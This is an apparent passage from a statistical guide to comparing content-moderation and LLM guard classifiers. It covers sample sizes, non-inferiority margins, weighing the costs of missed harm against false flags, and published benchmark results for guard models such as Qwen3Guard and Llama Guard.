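Some detectors are language models and can give different verdicts on the same message on different runs. Testers can reduce this noise by scoring each item several times and averaging the scores. In Miller's worked example with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Extra runs need no extra labels, but they can't remove the uncertainty from having only 198 questions.

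### Guessing the disagreement in advance

The operator needs an estimate of the disagreement rate before running the test, and a small labelled pilot set can supply one. Card and colleagues checked how well this works using 144 models submitted to SQuAD 2.0, a reading test with separate validation and test questions. They compared pairs of models and found that both the accuracy difference and the agreement rate on the validation questions had correlations of 0.99 with those on the test questions.

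They then selected the 19 submissions whose validation results implied at least 80% power to show an improvement over the previous best model. Of these, 14 (74%) showed a significant improvement on the test questions, close to the 80% expected at that power. But the validation and test questions came from the same source, so an operator whose pilot set is last year's flagged messages can't count on such a close match.

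Without a pilot, the operator can cautiously assume that the two detectors' errors are unrelated, which gives 15.6% disagreement in the running example. This should overstate the sample size needed, because detectors trained on similar data will probably make related errors. Miller's illustration falls between these cases. Miller assumes a variance of 1/9 for the difference between two models, about the same as for detectors that disagree on 11% of items, and calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions.

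The assumed difference, δ, should not come from the test itself. Card and colleagues warn that calculating power from the observed result only restates the p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if the detectors were equal). A result that just reaches significance will appear to have had about 50% power, whatever the true power was.

### Showing that the candidate is no worse

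An operator who only needs the candidate to be no worse can't establish that with a non-significant result from McNemar's test.

Suppose the incumbent and candidate detectors each catch 180 of the same 200 harmful messages, including six that the other misses. The measured difference and McNemar's statistic are both zero, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 3.4 percentage points worse for the candidate to 3.4 points better. If the candidate were 3.4 points worse, it would miss about a third more harmful messages than the incumbent.

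Drug regulators have rules for the same problem, which arises when a company wants to show that a new drug is about as good as an existing one. The US FDA's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the new drug is worse by at least a margin M unless the trial disproves it. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) uses the same rule, requiring the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference to lie above −M. This limits the risk of passing a drug that is worse by M or more to 2.5%.

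For two detectors with truly equal recall, the operator needs the measured difference to stay far enough above −M, and the sample size is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d ÷ M²

Showing that the new detector is no worse than the old one, within a margin of 2 points, takes about 1,180 harmful items if the two disagree on 6% of them. This is nearly twice the 609 needed to detect the 3-point improvement, so "no worse" is not an easier claim to prove. Halving the margin to 1 point raises the number to about 4,710. If each detector is tested on a separate sample and both have 90% recall, a 2-point margin takes about 3,530 harmful items per detector.

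The answer also depends heavily on how good the candidate really is:

| Candidate's true recall compared with incumbent's | Disagreement | Harmful items needed, 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points higher | 7% | 217 |
| Equal | 6% | 1,178 |
| 1 point lower | 6% | 4,702 |

A candidate that is clearly better passes easily. An operator who suspects that a cheaper model will be slightly worse, and is willing to accept that, should plan for the number of examples in the bottom row.

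A confidence interval can also lie above −M but entirely below zero. Suppose that among 10,000 harmful items, 350 are caught only by the incumbent and 250 only by the candidate. The interval for the candidate runs from 1.5 to 0.5 points worse. The candidate passes a 2-point margin even though the test has shown it is worse. These results are consistent because choosing a margin means deciding to tolerate some loss. The FDA's examples include an interval of this kind.

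The size of the margin is therefore the most important choice in the test. In the documentation for its experiment platform, Spotify distinguishes the margin from the smallest improvement a team wants to detect. That improvement affects only the planning, so a poor guess doesn't change the later analysis. A non-inferiority margin is part of the test itself, so changing it can change the verdict. An operator who picks the margin after seeing the interval can make almost any classifier pass.

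Regulators try to tie the margin to what the existing treatment achieves. Before the FDA evaluated reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, trials had shown that the standard drug cut the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1. Officials decided that a new drug had to keep at least half of that lower figure, so the trial had to rule out an increase in the death rate of 1.05 points.

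A detector's margin is easier to judge when expressed as missed messages. In the running example, losing 2 points of recall adds two misses a day to the present ten, or 730 more a year. Losses can also accumulate across replacements. An operator who accepts a 2-point loss at each of five successive replacements could go from 90% recall to 80% without any candidate failing its test. Comparing each candidate with a fixed minimum recall, as well as with the incumbent, prevents this.

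### Poor tests favour "no worse"

Badly chosen items usually make a good candidate fail a test of whether it is better, but in a non-inferiority test they can let a bad candidate pass. The FDA warns that "sloppiness" in non-inferiority studies biases them towards finding non-inferiority, and the European Medicines Agency makes a similar point about trials that cannot detect real differences.

Easy examples have this effect on a detector test. Suppose the candidate's recall is 5 points lower than the incumbent's on the harmful messages the service gets. Only one-fifth of the test set is messages like these, and the rest is crude examples that both detectors always catch. The measured loss will be about 1 point, and with enough items the candidate will pass a 2-point margin. Adding more crude examples would narrow the interval and make the result look more convincing.

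The European draft prefers trials with a third group of patients who get a placebo, where that is ethical, because the results can then show that the trial is able to distinguish a working drug from a useless one. An operator testing detectors can do the same with little extra work by scoring a third detector known to be worse, such as an old version, on the same labelled items. If the test can't distinguish that detector from the incumbent, a pass is weak evidence in the candidate's favour.

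### Ten categories of harm

Most operators care about several kinds of harm, and overall recall can hide a serious loss in one of them. If ten categories are equally common, a candidate could lose 20 points of recall on child abuse, gain 2.2 points on each of the other nine, and still have nearly the same overall recall.

An operator that requires the candidate to pass in every category will often reject an acceptable detector. Suppose it tests each of the ten categories with 80% power and the results are independent. A candidate whose recall equals the current detector's in every category then has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of passing all ten. If the results are correlated, the chance is somewhat higher, but it can't exceed 80%.

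To restore 80% power overall, each category needs a power of 0.8^(1/10), or 97.8%. The 0.84 in the formula becomes 2.01, so the sample size in every category grows by a factor of (1.96 + 2.01)² ÷ (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 2. With the 2-point margin and 6% disagreement, each category needs about 2,370 harmful items, for a total of 23,700. The service in the running example would take almost eight months to carry enough harmful messages if they were evenly divided among the categories, and longer if they weren't.

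Requiring a pass in every category doesn't increase the risk of accepting a bad candidate. If the candidate is unacceptable in even one category, it has at most a 2.5% chance of passing there, and so at most a 2.5% chance of passing overall. The operator therefore doesn't need to correct for running ten tests.

If an operator counts a significant improvement in any one of ten categories as success, it needs to correct for multiple comparisons. Without a correction, a candidate that is no different from the incumbent will succeed about 22% of the time. Dividing the 5% significance level by ten fixes this, but each category then needs about 70% more items.

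Few operators can collect 2,370 examples of every kind of harm. One compromise is to set a tight margin on overall recall and a looser one within each category. A set of 1,180 harmful items divided evenly among ten categories has 118 in each, enough to rule out a loss of about 9 points in all ten with 80% power overall. This would catch the collapse on child abuse in the example above, but not a loss of 4 or 5 points. Operators can also use larger samples and tighter margins for the categories where a miss does the most damage.

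If the candidate must pass one test of recall and another of false positives, each with 80% power, a good candidate passes both only 64% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 31% more harmful items and 31% more harmless ones.

### Setting the threshold on other data

All these calculations assume that the candidate's threshold was fixed before the test, but developers often try several thresholds on a labelled set and report the results for the best one.

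Suppose they want a false-positive rate of 0.3%. They score 1,000 harmless messages and set the threshold so that exactly three are flagged. Setting the threshold this way would give any detector a false-positive rate of 0.3% on this set. But the Wilson interval for 3 flags in 1,000, as calculated earlier, runs from 0.1% to 0.9%, or from 1,000 to 9,000 false flags a day on the live service.

Picking the best of several versions of a detector also inflates its measured recall. Say developers train five versions of a candidate, each with a true recall of 90%, and test them all on the same 100 harmful messages. If each pair of versions disagrees on 6% of the messages, the best of the five will score about 2 points above its true recall on average. An incumbent whose threshold was set years ago has no such inflation, so the comparison favours the candidate even though both detectors were tested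 on the same messages.

The remedy is to set the threshold on one labelled collection, freeze it, and run the comparison on another. An operator who sets the threshold by its false-positive rate can use harmless messages from ordinary traffic and save the scarce harmful ones for the test. If developers study the messages that a failed candidate missed and train the next candidate to catch them, the old test set has become training data and can no longer provide a fair test of that candidate.

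Card and colleagues caution that a model tuned heavily on its validation data may perform better on that data than on new items. If so, an operator who plans a sample size from the validation results will expect too large a difference and label too few items.

### What 100 harmful items can get wrong

Many operators will have far fewer harmful items than these formulas require. The binomial distribution gives the exact probability that a small test puts the two detectors in the wrong order. In the running example the candidate really is better, with a recall of 93% against 90%. This is how often it would fail to come out ahead on 100 harmful items:

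| Test | Candidate scores worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples of 100 | 18.6% | 7.6% |
| Same 100 items, 11% disagreement | 14.2% | 8.1% |
| Same 100 items, 7% disagreement | 8.6% | 8.2% |
| Same 100 items, 3% disagreement | 0% | 4.8% |

If each detector is tested on a separate sample, an operator who picks the one with the higher score would choose the worse detector almost one time in five. Testing both on the same items, when they disagree on 7% of them, cuts that chance by more than half.

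Waiting for a significant result protects against most of these reversals, but it can exaggerate the size of the effect when the study is small. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this a Type M error. They call a significant result in the wrong direction, which small studies can also produce, a Type S (sign) error.

Both depend on the true difference D divided by the standard error s. If Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x, then

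power = 1 − Φ(1.96 − D/s) + Φ(−1.96 − D/s)

and the share of significant results with the wrong sign is the last term divided by the power. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant differences divided by D. At 80% power, it is only 1.12 and sign errors are about one in a million. Gelman and Carlin found that exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and sign errors when it falls below about 10%.

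Applied to detectors, their formulas give:

| Test | True difference | Power | Wrong sign, if significant | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 609 items, 7% disagreement | 3 points | 80% | about 0% | 1.1 times |
| Same 100 items, 7% disagreement | 3 points | about 20% | 0.5% | 2.2 times |
| Separate samples of 100 | 3 points | 12% | 2.7% | 3.2 times |
| Separate samples of 100 | 0.5 points | 5% | 36% | 20 times |

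In the third row, with separate samples of 100, the two scores have to differ by about 7 or 8 points to be significant. The real difference is 3 points, so every significant result in the candidate's favour overstates it, and these results average nearly 10 points. An operator who announces that figure will find the improvement in use much smaller, even though the candidate is better.

Overestimates like this also make the next test too small. If the operator believes that recall rose from 90% to 98%, the formula for separate samples gives only 138 harmful items per detector for a follow-up test. If the real difference is 3 points, that test has a power of about 14%. For this reason, Gelman and Carlin insist that the assumed difference should come from outside the study. For a detector, the operator could use the gains from previous replacements, provided that they were estimated in large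 tests.

Not everyone thinks the two errors are useful concepts. In *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* (2026), Daniël Lakens, Enrico Toffalini, Gianmarco Altoè and others argue that researchers worried about sign errors should test against a minimum effect instead of zero. To guard against exaggeration, they prefer measures such as the critical effect size, the smallest observed difference that would count as significant. Lakens had gone further in a 2025 blog post, *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, calling the idea of a sign error "conceptually incoherent". Gelman replied there that he still recommends the calculations when people select results by significance, though he seldom uses them himself because he seldom selects results that way.

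The dispute matters little for replacing a detector, since both sides accept that small tests exaggerate the effects that reach significance. The critics' two suggestions are also easy to follow. Testing against a minimum effect works like the non-inferiority test, except that the cut-off is a worthwhile gain instead of a tolerable loss. If testers also report the critical effect size, a manager can see that a test with 100 harmful items per detector could never have shown a significant 3-point improvement.

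## Theory: unequal costs of missed harm and false alarms

The candidate in the running example has higher recall and fewer false positives, so it beats the incumbent no matter how bad each kind of error is. Many real candidates are better on one and worse on the other. Suppose the candidate's recall were 88% instead of 93%, with its false-positive rate still at 0.3%. It would miss 12 harmful messages a day compared with the incumbent's 10, but it would wrongly flag about 3,000 harmless ones compared with the incumbent's 5,000. Collecting more labels can't show which detector is better until someone decides how many false flags are as bad as one miss.

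### The break-even ratio

Decision theorists put a price on each error and add up:

daily cost = misses × cost of a miss + false flags × cost of a false flag

The gain from a swap is the incumbent's daily cost minus the candidate's. Here it equals 2,000 times the cost of a false flag minus 2 times the cost of a miss, so the candidate is better only if the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false flag is below the break-even ratio of about 1,000.

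| One miss costs as much as | Incumbent's daily cost, in false flags | Candidate's daily cost, in false flags |
|---|---|---|
| 100 false flags | 6,000 | 4,200 |
| 500 false flags | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 1,000 false flags | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| 2,000 false flags | 25,000 | 27,000 |
| 10,000 false flags | 105,000 | 123,000 |

Only the ratio of the two costs affects the choice, so the operator doesn't need to put either in dollars, but it does need to know what happens after a false flag. If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, 1,000 false flags take a little over eight hours, and the operator has to decide whether catching one more harmful message is worth a day of a reviewer's time. If the service blocks flagged messages automatically, the operator has to weigh that catch against blocking 1,000 harmless messages.

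Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, recommends the same sum written with rates:

cost per message = prevalence × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate × cost of a false flag

Testers can measure the two error rates on a test set with harmful and harmless items in any proportion, then calculate the measure using the prevalence of harmful items in the live service. The error rates still depend on which items the set contains. Researchers in speaker recognition use this measure routinely, but Ferrer knows of no other field where it is standard.

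Ferrer also compares each system with one that ignores its input. A detector that flags nothing would miss all 100 harmful messages, so the incumbent is worth running only if a miss is more than about 56 times as bad as a false flag. If a miss were more than about 99,500 times as bad, flagging every message would be better. An operator who thinks the incumbent is worth running has already accepted a ratio between those two. Plain accuracy counts every error equally, so the detector that flags nothing, which is right 99.99% of the time, beats both of the others.

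Weights on error rates also imply how many false flags count as much as one miss. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how Google researchers set thresholds by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 5 on miss rates and 50 on false-positive rates on the data sets that measure overtriggering. The running example has about 10,000 harmless messages for every harmful one, so one point of false-positive rate is about 10,000 times as many messages as one point of miss rate. With one data set of each kind, one miss would therefore count as much as about 1,000 false flags, even though the weight on the false-positive rate is ten times larger.

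Before arguing about the ratio, the operator should try other thresholds for the candidate. If a lower one brings its recall to 90% with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, it makes fewer false flags than the incumbent for the same number of misses, and nobody has to settle the price. (The costs also determine the best threshold, through a rule about likelihood ratios.)

### Dividing the labelling budget

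An operator with a fixed labelling budget has to divide it between harmful and harmless items. If k is the cost of a miss in false flags, the gain in false flags a day is

gain = 100 × k × (rise in recall) + 999,900 × (fall in false-positive rate)

With m harmful and n harmless items, both scored by both detectors, the variance of the estimated gain is

(100 × k × s₁)² ÷ m + (999,900 × s₂)² ÷ n

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the item-by-item difference between the detectors on harmful and harmless items. Each is close to the square root of the disagreement rate. Moving one label from harmless to harmful shrinks the first term by about (100 × k × s₁)² ÷ m² and increases the other by about (999,900 × s₂)² ÷ n². The variance is smallest when these two changes are equal, which gives

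m ÷ n = (100 × k × s₁) ÷ (999,900 × s₂)

This is a version of Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. *TS-Neyman* (2026) states the general rule that each group's share of the sample should be proportional to its size times its standard deviation. This version also multiplies by the cost of an error.

Suppose the detectors disagree on 6% of harmful items and 0.6% of harmless ones. Then s₁ is about 0.245, s₂ is about 0.077, and m ÷ n is roughly k ÷ 3,200. This gives about one harmful item for every three harmless ones when the cost ratio k is 1,000, and about three for every one when k is 10,000.

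With 10,000 labels and a ratio of 1,000, the best split is about 2,400 harmful and 7,600 harmless, and the 95% interval for the gain is about ±2,000 false flags a day. An even split would need 27% more labels for the same precision. A random sample of live traffic would need about 575 times as many, because it contains so few harmful messages.

An even split is also a good choice when people disagree about the ratio. It needs 27% more labels than the best split whether the true ratio is 1,000 or 10,000. An operator who plans for one of those ratios and later adopts the other needs about 2.5 times as many labels as the best split would.

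The formula assumes the operator knows the prevalence. If the service really carries 50 harmful messages a day instead of 100, the candidate adds only one miss a day and the break-even ratio doubles to 2,000. Platforms can estimate prevalence more efficiently than by random sampling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a method that picks risky-looking items more often and weights each by the inverse of its chance of selection.

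It also assumes that harmful and harmless items cost the same to find and label. If a harmful item costs 100 times as much as a harmless one, the best ratio of harmful to harmless items falls by a factor of √100, or 10. If it costs 1,000 times as much, the best ratio is one harmful item to about 32 harmless ones.

The disagreement rates are usually guesses too. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024), Neyman allocation based on predicted variances sometimes did worse than the baseline, though better predictions fixed this. In *Optimal sampling ratios in comparative diagnostic trials*, Dong, Tang and Rosenberger (2012) suggest starting with a guess and correcting it partway through. Their example compared two cancer markers in 353 patients. Based on the first 120, the best ratio was about three patients with cancer to every two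 without. Changing to that ratio would have raised power from 43.8% to 50.9%.

### Costs set the margin

The same arithmetic gives an upper limit for the non-inferiority margin. A loss of recall is tolerable only while the extra misses cost less than the false flags saved:

largest acceptable number of extra misses a day = false flags saved a day ÷ k

The candidate raises 2,000 fewer false flags a day. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false flags, the operator can accept two more misses a day, which is 2 points of recall. If a miss is as bad as 500, the limit is 4 points. If it is as bad as 10,000, the limit is 0.2 points, and the earlier formula for showing that a candidate is no worse requires about 118,000 harmful items, or a little over three years of the service's traffic. So when misses are much worse than false flags, the operator may never be able to prove that the candidate's loss of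 recall is small enough.

A candidate that loses exactly the break-even amount brings no gain, so a sensible margin is smaller than that amount. The saving in false flags is also uncertain. With 10,000 examples labeled harmless, its 95% interval runs from about 500 to 3,500 a day. If the operator uses the lower end of that interval, much as the FDA did when it set the margin for reteplase, the limit at a ratio of 1,000 falls from 2 points to half a point.

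*Planning clinically relevant biomarker validation studies* describes a similar way to plan a study of a medical test. The planners agree on a "discomfort range" for the number needed to treat, which is the number of patients treated for one to benefit. They then convert this range into the lowest recall and the highest false-positive rate at which the test would be useful.

### Capping one error

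In Neyman-Pearson classification, the operator caps one kind of error and minimizes the other. This doesn't require deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one missed harm. For example, the operator could require a recall of at least 90% and, among the detectors that meet this requirement, choose the one that raises the fewest false alarms.

A classifier that meets the cap on a test set can still have a true error rate above it. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 items each and on each one chose the threshold that just met a 5% cap. About half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate above 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several subsets of the data, did no better.

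An operator can limit the risk of exceeding a cap on the miss rate by choosing a stricter threshold, using items held out from training. With a 10% cap and 1,000 harmful items, it might set the threshold so that the detector misses exactly 100 of them. To keep the risk that the true miss rate exceeds 10% to 5%, it can allow only 84 misses. For a 5% cap at the same risk, it needs at least 59 harmful items, which is also the number a detector must catch without a miss to support a recall of 95%.

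Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, found a similar failure rate in real models, including some for content moderation. Thresholds chosen by assuming the models' scores were accurate exceeded the cap in about half of the settings tested. Thresholds chosen by Learn Then Test exceeded it in 7.8%. This method uses the binomial distribution to test a list of thresholds in a fixed order, and stops at the first one that fails.

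A cap on the share of passed items that are harmful does little when harm is rare. Messoudi and Mansar set such caps at levels from 5% to 50%, on test sets that were 44% to 67% positive. In the running example, only 0.01% of messages are harmful, so the service would meet even the 5% cap with no detector at all. A cap on the miss rate doesn't have this problem. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) treats the miss rate as the risk to control, while *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) concentrates on false alarms.

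*Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of the field, points out that methods based on costs require someone to know the costs and don't guarantee a limit on either error. Neyman-Pearson methods avoid both problems by capping one error, but the choice of cap still implies a trade-off between the two. If the required recall is 90%, the operator must reject the candidate with 88% recall even if it never raises a false alarm. If the required recall is 85%, the operator must prefer that candidate to the incumbent even if it saves only one false flag a day. The uncapped error can also become large, as *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) notes. A cap makes most sense when a law or contract already sets one.

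### Net benefit

Medical researchers have a measure that keeps the price visible. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006, and Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give its central formula:

net benefit = recall × prevalence − false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence) × w

The weight w comes from the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor would act. A doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer has a threshold of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. This doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so w is 1/9.

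For a harm detector, w is 1 divided by the cost ratio. At a ratio of 1,000, the incumbent's daily net benefit is 90 − 5,000/1,000 = 85, as if it caught 85 harmful messages and raised no false alarms. The candidate's is 88 − 3,000/1,000, also 85. The detector with the higher net benefit always has the lower expected cost, because net benefit is a fixed number minus a positive multiple of expected cost. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, so people who weigh missed harm and false alarms differently can use the same graph.

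Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023) also argue, more controversially, in *Decision curve analysis* that someone who has to decide now should choose the option with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. Their example is a hypothetical model, tested on 600 men, that would spare 9 in every 100 an unnecessary biopsy. At a 10% threshold, the study would need about 20,000 men before the confidence intervals around the model's curve excluded the result of giving everyone a biopsy. At a 5% threshold, even 250,000 men would give low power. They argue that insisting on significance would keep useful models from patients.

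Harm detectors have the same problem. If a miss is as bad as 500 false flags, the candidate's true gain is equivalent to avoiding 1,000 false flags a day, but showing this with 80% power takes about 63,000 labeled examples, of which 8,600 must be harmful. If a test with 10,000 optimally divided examples happened to estimate the gain correctly, its 95% interval would run from a loss of about 760 to a gain of about 2,760. Yet if all sizes of gain or loss were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the candidate is better would be about 87%. Vickers and colleagues would adopt it and use the remaining doubt to decide whether to collect more data.

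Their argument is weaker for detectors than for biopsies. A doctor has a patient waiting, whereas an operator can usually keep the incumbent for another month and label more messages. Developers also tend to propose a candidate because it scored well, which makes its measured gain too high on average. But if the candidate really is better, each month's delay is as bad as 30,000 false flags.

### The price hidden in F1

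F1 combines precision and recall without asking anyone for a cost. In terms of counts, it is

F1 = 2 × catches ÷ (2 × catches + misses + false flags)

F1 gives misses and false flags equal weight, but it also counts catches, which changes the trade-off. If a detector catches one more harmful message, its F1 stays the same only if it also raises 2/F1 − 1 more false flags. The metric therefore fixes how many false flags offset one extra catch, and that number depends on the score.

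On a test set that is half harmful, the incumbent's F1 is 0.945 and the candidate's is 0.935. At these scores, F1 weights one miss the same as about 1.1 false flags. On live traffic, the incumbent's F1 is 0.035 and the candidate's is 0.055, and one miss weighs the same as between about 35 and 57 false flags. The ranking reverses when about 8% of the items are harmful, although neither the detectors nor anyone's priorities have changed. An operator who believes that one miss is as bad as 5,000 false flags should keep the incumbent, even though the candidate has the higher F1 on live traffic.

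Ferrer also points out that if two detectors have the same expected cost, with misses and false alarms weighted equally, the one that flags more items gets the higher F1, even if the extra flags are wrong.

Developers still often report F1. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, use it to tune detectors for failures in an AI agent's work, but warn against maximising it blindly. They suggest minimums of 80% for both precision and recall in an automated alerting system. In the running example, 80% precision would allow the incumbent about 22 false flags a day instead of 5,000, so a minimum that suits common failures may be impossible to meet for rare harm. *TWGuard* (2026) reports the false-positive rate alongside F1 because its developers had seen false alarms raise maintenance costs and annoy users.

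### Pricing a catastrophe

Many people object that nobody can assign a number to the harm of missing a bomb threat or a child's abuse. Even *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, which uses net benefit to plan breast radiotherapy, says that the profit from a correct decision and the loss from a false alarm cannot be measured in most applications.

The usual reply is that the operator only has to judge whether a miss is worse than 1,000 false flags. Someone who can't say whether a miss is as bad as 3,000 false flags or 300,000 can still answer that. An operator who refuses to answer is still making the trade-off, because keeping the incumbent means accepting 2,000 more false flags a day to prevent two misses.

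People can often make such judgements. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) asked 122 people to choose between two versions of a bowel scan. One found more cancers but sent more healthy people for an unnecessary colonoscopy. The median participant would accept 2,250 false alarms to find one more cancer. For polyps, which are less serious, the median was 6.

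But the study also shows how the reply can fail. The median was 4,250 false alarms for patients, the highest number on offer, and 1,250 for professionals. If the break-even ratio is 1,000, the more sensitive test is better by both medians, but if it is 2,000, it is better only by the patients' median, and the researchers leave open whose values should count. A quarter of the participants wouldn't accept a missed cancer even to avoid the highest number of false alarms on offer. Answers also depended on how the researchers put the question, since about a third of those who at first refused to trade changed their minds after being reminded of the harm that false alarms do.

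The break-even ratio is itself an estimate. Suppose a test with 1,000 harmful items correctly measures the candidate's recall as 2 points lower, and the two classifiers disagree on 6% of those items. The 95% interval for the loss runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 points, so the break-even ratio could be anywhere from about 570 to 4,100, even if the operator knows the reduction in false flags exactly. An operator who considers one miss as bad as 2,000 false flags can't tell from this test which classifier is better. With only 100 harmful items, the interval includes a gain in recall, in which case the candidate would be better however the operator weighs misses against false flags.

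The reply is weakest when most of the expected cost comes from a very rare disaster. Suppose a false flag costs a dollar, and one missed message in a million contributes to a disaster that costs $10 billion. The average miss then costs $10,000, and the operator should keep the incumbent. At one in 100 million, the average miss costs $100, and the operator should switch. The incumbent misses about 3,650 messages a year, so even at one in a million the service would have such a disaster only about once every 270 years. The operator therefore can't tell from its own records which rate is right, and people have little basis for guessing it.

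An operator can limit this problem by requiring a minimum recall for the most dangerous categories, such as requests about biological weapons. It can then use the break-even ratio only for harms such as insults and spam, where it sees the consequences of misses often enough to judge them.

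## Evidence from labelled test sets

An operator looking for a new detector can start with a public comparison, which ranks several detectors on the same labelled items. Three such comparisons from 2025 and 2026 used between 1,445 and 79,331 items. By the formulas above, even the smallest was large enough to reveal fairly small differences between detectors, yet the rankings disagree.

### Published prompts and new ones

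In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) ran ten freely available detectors on 1,445 prompts, 935 of them harmful. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy (the share of all prompts judged correctly) at 85.3%, with a bootstrap interval of 83.4% to 87.1%. WildGuard came second at 82.8% (80.8% to 84.8%). The intervals overlap, but McNemar's test on the shared prompts gave a p-value below 0.001 for the difference in accuracy.

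Ten detectors make 45 pairs, so Young divided the 5% significance level by 45 to correct for multiple comparisons. The stricter level roughly doubles the number of items a test needs. If two detectors disagree on 11% of harmful prompts, a test with 935 harmful prompts can detect a recall difference of about 3 points without the correction, or 4.5 points with it. An operator comparing one candidate with one incumbent has only one pair and doesn't need the correction.

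Of the 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from published collections and 145 were new. Young reports accuracy on both for nine of the detectors:

| Detector | Published prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% (1st) | 33.8% (5th) |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% (2nd) | 41.5% (4th) |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% (3rd) | 46.9% (3rd) |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% (4th) | 27.6% (7th) |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% (5th) | 24.1% (9th) |
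| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% (6th) | 51.0% (1st) |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% (7th) | 29.7% (6th) |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% (8th) | 49.7% (2nd) |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% (9th) | 24.8% (8th) |

Young suspects that some developers trained their detectors on the published prompts, but acknowledges that the results can't prove it. The new prompts may simply be harder or different in style.

Part of the drop in accuracy comes from the change in class balance. Young's totals imply that the published set had 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, while the new set had 135 harmful and 10 harmless. Llama Guard 3 8B passes 97% of harmless prompts but catches only 22% of harmful ones. At those rates on both sets, its accuracy would be about 51% on the published prompts and 27% on the new ones. These figures are close to what Young measured, and the model's recall hardly changed between the two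 sets.

The same totals imply that Qwen3Guard's recall fell from about 90% on the published harmful prompts to between 29% and 36% on the new ones.

The class balance also helps explain which models ranked highest on the new prompts. A detector that flagged everything would score 93% on them and beat all nine. Llama Guard 3 1B and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B came first and second, but they were the worst of the ten on harmless prompts, judging only about 65% correctly. Young suggests that they may be better choices where new attacks are likely, but they would wrongly flag about a third of harmless messages like these.

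The new set is also small. Llama Guard 3 1B got 74 of the 145 prompts right and Granite Guardian 3.3 got 68. That gap of six would be significant at the 5% level only if the two models differed on nine prompts or fewer. The gap of 25 between Llama Guard 3 1B and Qwen3Guard is significant at that level however often they differ. The ten harmless prompts give almost no information about false positives, because a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate of 26%.

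### Fourteen detectors, 79,331 samples

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) combined four public collections into 79,331 samples, 43,393 of them labelled unsafe. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen Guard had the highest recall, 84%. Meta's Llama Guard 4 missed 67% of the unsafe samples and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard missed 75%. The study gives no confidence intervals, but with this many unsafe samples the interval for Qwen Guard's recall would be about ±0.35 points.

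Harsh and colleagues ranked the detectors by recall because they consider misses worse than false alarms. Qwen Guard's published recall and precision imply that it also flagged 46% of the samples labelled safe. It came fifth by accuracy, while Nemotron Safety came first by both accuracy and F1. Even F1 is a weak test on this set, because a detector that flagged every sample would score 0.71, higher than eight of the 14 detectors.

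Qwen Guard sorts content into safe, controversial and unsafe, and its first place also depended on the researchers counting "controversial" as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, Qwen Guard's recall would have been 47%, putting it tenth, and its false-positive rate would have dropped to about 7%. gpt-oss-safeguard had about the same false-positive rate but caught only 25% of unsafe samples. Qwen Guard therefore still looks better than gpt-oss-safeguard on this set, but by 22 points of recall instead of the 59 points under the original counting.

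Large failures on small parts of the set barely change the overall score. Qwen Guard caught 84 of 154 forbidden requests from the StrongREJECT collection, while the next four detectors in the ranking each caught all 154. Chance can't explain a difference of 70, but these requests make up only 0.4% of the unsafe samples. About 85% of the whole set is snippets of ordinary web text, so someone choosing a detector for a chatbot might reasonably care more about the 154 requests.

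Other parts of the test set are too small to rank the classifiers. The set has 173 samples about suicide and self-harm. MD-Judge, another open detector, caught 172 of them, and Qwen Guard caught 169. A difference of three can't be statistically significant if the two classifiers disagree on only a handful of samples.

### An average of three test sets

Artificial Analysis says it ran its 2026 comparison independently, although its partner, Nvidia, had several detectors in the test. Artificial Analysis published the instructions it gave every detector and concluded that no detector is best for everyone, because some catch more harmful content and others wrongly flag safe content less often.

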